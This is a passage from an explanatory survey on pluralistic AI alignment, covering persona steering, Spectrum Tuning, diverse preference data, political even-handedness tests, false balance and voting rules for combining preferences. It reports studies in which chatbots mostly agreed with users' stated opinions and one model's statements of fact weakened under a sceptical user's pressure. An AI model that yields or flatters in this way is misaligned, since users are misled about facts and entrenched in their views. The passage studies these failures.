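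### When a persona becomes a stereotype

Telling a model to answer as a certain kind of person takes much less effort than other ways of steering it, but the model may produce an outsider's idea of that person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants* with 3,200 people and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They covered 16 US identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers checked which of these two sets of answers the models' answers resembled more.

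In one question, the researchers asked what it is like to have a given identity in America. They compared the answers in six ways for each of the four models, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect on labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

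Across 100 answers per group, the personas' answers were also less varied than real people's on nearly every measure for all four models. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, it began to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute both the outsider's perspective and the lack of variety to training that rewards likely text, and they expect newer models trained in the same way to have these problems too. Their explanation for the outsider's perspective is plausible, because writers rarely state their identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone describing blind people. The lack of variety is harder to explain this way, because the cross-entropy loss they blame is lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in its training text. Assistant training, which all four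 models had also received, is a likelier cause, since base models' answers usually vary more.

A large change in a model's answers can therefore be mistaken for successful steering. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether the instruction brought the model closer to the people it was supposed to represent:

$$\Delta = D(\text{default answers},\,\text{group}) - D(\text{steered answers},\,\text{group})$$

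D is a distance such as total variation, so a positive Δ means that steering helped. For example, Durmus and colleagues asked about sex between unmarried adults. With the answers grouped into "unacceptable" and everything else, telling the assistant to answer for a Russian changed its answers greatly but raised its distance from Russians' answers from 0.30 to 0.43, so Δ is −0.13.

People's own statements are better evidence of their views than demographic labels are, as the competition to predict individual annotators' answers also found. Wang and colleagues found that demographic labels aren't necessary if a developer only wants more varied ideas, because personality types or random character descriptions produced at least as wide a range.

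### Training on varied answers

Ordinary post-training gives a model one good answer per question. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained base models on many valid answers to the same task. They compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, preferences between chatbot responses, poems and random draws from known distributions.

Each training example starts with a description of a task, followed by a series of answers in random order. For car-free streets, the description might be "Residents of a city say whether it should expand its car-free streets", followed by "yes", "yes, with exemptions", "yes", "no" and so on. The loss counts only the answers, not the description or the questions. The model can use only the description to predict the first answer, so its loss is lowest if its probabilities match the spread of answers. For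 later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. If all the answers come from one person, the model has to infer what that person is like. A fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model has to rely on the answers alone.

The researchers tested the method on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using datasets excluded from training. They measured distance from the true distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and increases as the two distributions differ more. The table shows averages across the three models.

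| Version of the model | Divergence from target distribution | Distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary assistant | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The last column comes from 22 other tasks where a program could check whether an output was valid. The base models often ignored the description and produced invalid outputs, while the assistants followed it but repeated themselves.

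Spectrum Tuning is modestly better than the base model at matching distributions. In 21 comparisons, it did better in ten, about as well in ten and worse in one. It outperformed the assistants by much more, but the researchers measured that gap with option probabilities, the method that makes assistants look worst. The amount of varied data also mattered, since with a tenth of the training examples the divergence was 0.086, no better than the base model's.

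The method also improved steering towards individuals. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B predicted another answer correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the assistant. The versions differed more in loss, which measures how much probability each gave to the person's actual answer. That probability was typically (by geometric mean) 26% for the tuned version, 22% for the base model and under 2% for the assistant. When the assistant was wrong, it had given the person's actual answer almost no probability.

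The tuned models did worse than ordinary assistants on general tests of ability, and they often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for giving the best single answer and for matching a distribution, because the two goals may conflict too much for one model. A developer could then use one model to talk to users and another to estimate how a population would respond.

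### People can only choose among the answers they see

Preference training can't teach a model a view that none of the candidate responses expresses. Suppose 2% of a model's answers about car-free streets are against them, and annotators choose among four sampled answers. The chance that at least one of the four is against car-free streets is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, an annotator who opposes car-free streets has to pick an answer they disagree with, and that answer is recorded as their preference.

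Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this problem in practice. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses to everyday requests. The researchers selected responses that differed along two dimensions from research on world values: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus physical and economic security. For example, a traditional response to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

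They then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, the models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of participants' scores. Part of that gap may be noise, because each participant's score on a dimension rests on only about seven requests. Even people who chose at random would have had different scores from one another.

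The lack of variety in the models' own answers doesn't depend on those scores. In sets of four answers sampled separately from one model, a traditional response appeared only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it varies the wording but may not change the values behind it.

To remedy this, the researchers asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single request, much as verbalized sampling asks for several answers at once. The prompt didn't name any values, but traditional responses now appeared in 60% of the sets and security-minded ones in 53%. The remedy is incomplete, since each kind was still missing from at least 40% of the sets.

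To test whether this affects what models learn, the researchers trained two Llama models to favour each of the four values in turn, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred response in each set. After fine-tuning on separately sampled responses, the models expressed the intended value better than the originals only about half the time, roughly what chance would give, even when the responses came from 21 different models. After fine-tuning on the deliberately varied responses, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The choice of candidate responses can therefore determine whether training has any effect. Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the trained models.

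The researchers used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions divide on a single prompt.

### What developers ask of their assistants

The constitution by Askell and Carlsmith (January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec both call for several perspectives on contested questions, which is close to Overton pluralism. Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that people who ask about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

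Neither company supplies a list of reasonable views for every question, so much depends on the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith say they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. Rules, they say, are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but can fail in situations nobody foresaw. Relying on judgement makes it hard for users to check whether an answer to a contested question has left out a view it should have included.

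Anthropic tests even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposing political sides, covering hundreds of stances. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of car-free streets and one against. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 about 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

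Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade responses to 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats such answers. The gaps among the top models are too small to rank them with confidence.

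Axios reports that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model in OpenAI's own tests, but this comparison doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with other companies' models.

Even-handedness is also a narrower standard than Overton pluralism. An assistant that wrote equally good essays for and against car-free streets would do well on Anthropic's test even if it never mentioned exemptions, the option that 30% of residents want.

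## How should one answer be chosen when people disagree?

An assistant can describe several views in prose, but some tasks allow only one outcome. A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and every app needs a default setting. When people disagree about preferences, rules for combining those preferences can help make the choice. When they disagree about a fact, the answer should follow the evidence, however many people believe otherwise.

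### False balance

Journalists can create false balance by quoting one expert from each side of an issue on which nearly all experts agree. This can make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers correct for false balance when they know how many experts hold each view. In one experiment, 393 people each read a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

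On statements with this much agreement, people who also read the two comments thought there was less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On statements that divided the economists, the comments made little difference. The effect was modest, but everyone saw the exact percentages, which should have made the comments easy to discount. Koehler suggests that people may give too little thought to how the comments were chosen.

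An assistant that gives each side of a settled question one paragraph could have the same effect, even if it adds that nearly all experts support one side. Koehler's experiments didn't involve assistants, so they don't show how large that effect would be.

The BBC and the US broadcaster NPR tell their journalists to make clear where the weight of evidence lies. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that doing so can reduce some of the uncertainty audiences perceive when they read conflicting claims. Northwestern University (2022) describes a study by Imundo and Rapp in which emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers. But Koehler's participants had even more precise information, and the paired comments still misled them. An assistant should therefore avoid the paired format on settled questions and describe a fringe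 claim as one that experts reject.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether a sceptical user can push models into false balance. Three small open models answered questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and none gave a falsely balanced answer in a single reply. When the user was strongly sceptical, a Llama model used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, the Llama model's statements of fact also weakened, although its rebuttals of myths grew stronger. The single-reply results come mainly from counting phrases, so they are a better measure of how firmly a model worded its answer than of whether the answer was right.

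Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat an open question as settled. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that on matters of opinion, models tended to pick arguments that justified their answer and often ignored opposing ones. The prompts asked for a yes or no, which encourages one-sided answers. Even so, the models tended to avoid answering directly on abortion and LGBT rights. They may have learned to treat a few famous controversies as open without recognising other contested questions.

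### Telling settled questions from open ones

Because most controversies mix facts and values, a model could split a question into parts rather than rely on a list of controversial topics. It could treat a part as factual if better measurements would resolve the disagreement about it, and as a matter of values otherwise. For the factual parts, the model can check what people who have studied the evidence conclude.

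Koehler's economic statements show why the split matters. On the panel, 86% agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare, by increasing the supply of taxis and getting them to the people who want them most. One economist who disagreed called it "probably a good policy" but objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare and that some people would lose. He or she seems to have accepted the prediction about taxis but rejected the definition of welfare. The consensus is good evidence about the supply of taxis, but much weaker evidence that the policy is fair.

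A factual question can also be unsettled. The same panel split 38% to 36%, with 27% uncertain, on whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. A model should report that split, because a two-point lead doesn't justify giving only one answer.

When experts agree on a fact but most people believe something else, a model should give the experts' answer. It can add that many people disagree. In 2016, Koehler reported that about 97% of both scientific reports and experts supported the view that humans are causing global warming, while a substantial part of the public did not believe it.

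The experts' answer deserves this weight because they have examined the evidence. The jury theorems imply that having many experts agree adds little if they all rely on the same flawed study, so a model should also look for independent lines of evidence. Experts have no special authority on values. Economists can estimate how higher fares affect waiting times, but they are no better placed than anyone else to say whether richer passengers should get the taxis when it rains.

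### Three rules and three answers

When a disagreement is about preferences, someone has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose a forum with 100 members needs one setting for crude jokes. Sixty members enjoy the jokes and forty find them hurtful. The moderators can leave the jokes visible, blur them until a reader clicks, or remove them. The table shows how much each member would benefit from each option, on a scale of 0 to 10.

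| Setting | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 10 | 0 | 6 | Maximal lottery |
| Blurred | 9 | 4 | 7 | Highest average benefit |
| Removed | 6 | 6 | 6 | Best outcome for the worst-off group |

The highest-average rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Compared with leaving the jokes visible, blurring them takes one point from each of the 60 and gives four points to each of the 40, so blurring wins even though 60% of members would vote against it. To apply the rule, a developer needs measures of benefit that are comparable between people, which ordinary preference comparisons don't provide.

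The rule also does not guarantee the minority anything. If members who enjoy the jokes made up 90% of the forum, leaving the jokes visible would have the highest average, 9.0 compared with 8.5 for blurring, and the other 10% would get no benefit.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. If r_u is the reward model for group u, the language model's training looks for the π that achieves

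$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, the program repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward.

In the larger of their two experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators from pairs of groups with different tastes in responses. The table shows results for standard training, which uses one reward model, at different ratios of majority to minority annotators. Accuracy is how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices in one of the pairs. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, averaged over three pairs.

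| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57% | 57% |

With a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip. Compared with using that model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by about 12 points, with no apparent loss for the majority. Each win rate is based on only 50 prompts per pair, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4 served as both annotator and judge.

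The lack of a trade-off probably reflects the tastes tested. In the smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. On the forum, no setting gives both groups what they want. Compared with blurring the jokes, removing them raises the minority's score from 4 to 6 but lowers the majority's from 9 to 6.

Critics often object that protecting the worst-off lets a small group decide for everyone. They are right about the strict version of the rule, which ignores group size. If 99 members enjoyed the jokes and one found them hurtful, the moderators would still have to remove the jokes, even though the average benefit would be 6 with the jokes removed and 9.9 with them left visible. The rule also gives people a reason to exaggerate their suffering. And since the result depends on how the developer divides people into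 groups, defining a new group can change the outcome for everyone.

A less extreme version guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the average. On the forum, a minimum of 4 would allow blurring. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, tested such minimums on the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Under the highest-average rule, some annotators were worse off than if the model had picked responses at random. A guaranteed minimum prevented this, but the higher it was, the more it reduced the average benefit, and a small number of annotators accounted for that loss. The calculation assumes that 15 features of a response are enough to represent what each person wants. Still, it gives the objection some empirical support, and it suggests developers can limit the loss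 by lowering the minimum.

Protecting the worst-off also requires better data. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison per annotator, researchers can't tell whether an even split comes from indifference or from strong opposing preferences, but that two per annotator can be enough under mild conditions.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. Let M(a,b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, minus the share who prefer b to a. The probabilities p(a) have to satisfy

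$$\sum_a p(a)\,M(a,b)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every option } b$$

On the forum, leaving the jokes visible beats each alternative by 60 votes to 40, so it gets all the probability. It would too if it won by 51 votes to 49. The rule chooses at random only when no option beats or ties with every other.

Suppose instead that the forum has three groups. Forty members prefer visible, then blurred, then removed, and 35 prefer blurred, then removed, then visible. The other 25 prefer removed, then visible, then blurred, because they think that blurring only draws attention to the jokes. Visible now beats blurred by 30 points, blurred beats removed by 50, and removed beats visible by 20. The maximal lottery gives visible a probability of 50%, blurred 20% and removed 30%. Against visible, this lottery breaks even on average, because it picks blurred 20% of the time, which loses by 30 points, and removed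 30% of the time, which wins by 20 points.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small Gemma model on 2,048 synthetic comparisons based on their example of red, blue and green. The copy trained with standard RLHF favoured red when green was an option, but the copy trained towards a maximal lottery almost always gave the majority's favourite, blue, whether or not green was an option. When preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the maximal lottery copy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy settled on one. These one-word tests confirm that the training works as the theory predicts, but don't show how it would affect long answers to real questions.

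Maximal lotteries protect the majority from irrelevant options and exact copies of an answer, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the result. However, they ignore how strongly people feel. A narrow, stable majority always gets its preferred answer, so they do not reduce majority-viewpoint bias where one side is larger. When they randomise, two identical posts can receive different treatment, which users of a moderation system would find hard to accept.

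A random dictatorship spreads influence more evenly by picking one person at random and doing what that person wants. On the original forum, there would be a 60% chance that the jokes stay visible and a 40% chance that the moderators remove them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. But the 60 members would get an average benefit of 8.4 and the other 40 would get 2.4, so both groups would be better off with blurring. The lottery can never select this compromise because it is nobody's first choice.

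Developers can also use voting to choose among a model's candidate answers at the time of use. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, ranks the candidates. This resembles jury learning, but the jurors vote instead of having their ratings averaged. To keep paraphrases of one answer from splitting the vote, Freedman uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those jurors' next choices until one answer wins. Suppose 60 jurors want a lenient answer but split evenly between two near-identical versions, while 40 want a strict one. The strict answer wins if only first choices count, but a lenient version wins 60 to 40 under instant-runoff voting.

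### Seeking agreement before choosing

All of these rules treat people's preferences and the available options as fixed. Another approach is to look for an option that both sides can accept, which may mean writing a new one. Suppose 95% of the forum's majority and 20% of its minority approve of leaving the jokes visible, while 65% of the majority and 60% of the minority approve of blurring them. Leaving them visible has more approval overall, 65% to 63%. But a rule that requires support from both groups could multiply the two groups' approval rates, and blurring would then win by 0.39 to 0.19.

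Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, used this kind of calculation to choose principles for training a model. About 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to propose 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Polis sorted the participants into opinion groups, and the researchers favoured statements with support across the groups. A language model then used the resulting principles to judge responses during training.

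About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

The participants decided less than the name suggests, because the researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions. Statements that divided the groups tended to drop out, so the method gives the least guidance on the most contested questions. Halpern and colleagues add that someone still has to decide what happens when principles conflict. Principles of honesty and kindness might both have wide support, but that wouldn't determine how to answer a user who wants praise for a bad poem.

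The Habermas Machine, described by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in 2024, writes a new answer based on the opinions of a small group. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a draft. Members then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write revised versions.

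The research involved 5,734 participants in the UK. In one comparison, participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Groups also tended to be less divided after the process. Text analysis showed that the revised statements respected the majority's position but gave the minority's critiques, which a majority vote would have ignored, more weight than the minority's share of the group.

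The human mediators in that comparison were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator. Members never address one another directly, which is far from the open debate that Habermas had in mind. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a false statement. And people may endorse a statement because it is vague. Everyone might be pleased with "The forum should respect all its members," but the moderators still wouldn't know what to do with the jokes.

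Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses bridging, which favours content that people with different viewpoints both rate highly. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The basic algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a baseline, i_u is how generous the user is, and f_u f_n is how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. In the published version, a note generally needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

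Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of +1 rate a note 1, and ten with a viewpoint of −1 rate it 0. The note's average rating is 0.9. If μ is 0.2 and all the raters are equally generous, the ratings fit exactly when i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note therefore stays hidden, and would do so even with 900 supporters. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which changes the exact numbers.)

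Bridging is better suited to finding acceptable compromises than to deciding what is true. It protects users from a majority that rates its opponents' posts as misleading, but notes often concern facts, and either side can block a correct note by rejecting it. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has been in legal conflict with X, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which volunteers had written accurate notes. For 74% of the posts, X did not show those notes to all users. The group chose the posts itself, so the figure may not apply to the whole site. In the same year, Chuai and colleagues found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts after X expanded the notes system, and suggested that notes appear too late to stop the early spread.

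### Giving each user their own answer

Personalization avoids choosing a single answer by adapting the model to each user. On the forum, each member could set their own filter. The 60 would then get 10 points each and the 40 would get 6, for an average of 8.4, higher than under any shared setting.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on combined preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Personalized models did 15% to 30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. Personalization can also require little data from each user. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a reward model to a new person, because different people's reward models share most of their parts.

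The main risk is that people will hear mostly what they already believe. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. Agreement isn't always a fault, since some of the opinions were correct, such as that climate change is a serious problem. Newer models may also behave differently. But these chatbots had only one message from the user, and a model that remembers someone's opinions for months could tailor its agreement much more closely.

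Gârbacea accepts this risk but points out that a shared model can also narrow opinion, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea proposes limiting what developers personalize. Tone, length and technical level can follow the user's preferences, but factual accuracy and protection against harm to others must be the same for everyone. For value-laden topics, which fall in between, Gârbacea asks for transparency, user control and constraints that prevent the model from reinforcing biased or harmful patterns.

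The limits on facts and style are sensible, but they don't resolve the hardest part, which is how to handle value-laden topics. Majority-viewpoint bias matters most there, and the proposal relies on safeguards that developers would still have to design and test. For instance, a model could learn that a user wants short answers without learning that the user opposes car-free streets, and give everyone the same range of views on the plan. Users who want arguments for their own side could still ask for them.

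Personalization also can't replace a shared decision when the outcome affects other people. A filter works for jokes that a member would rather not see. But if the jokes are about that member, the filter doesn't stop everyone else from reading them, and the moderators still have to decide whether to remove them.
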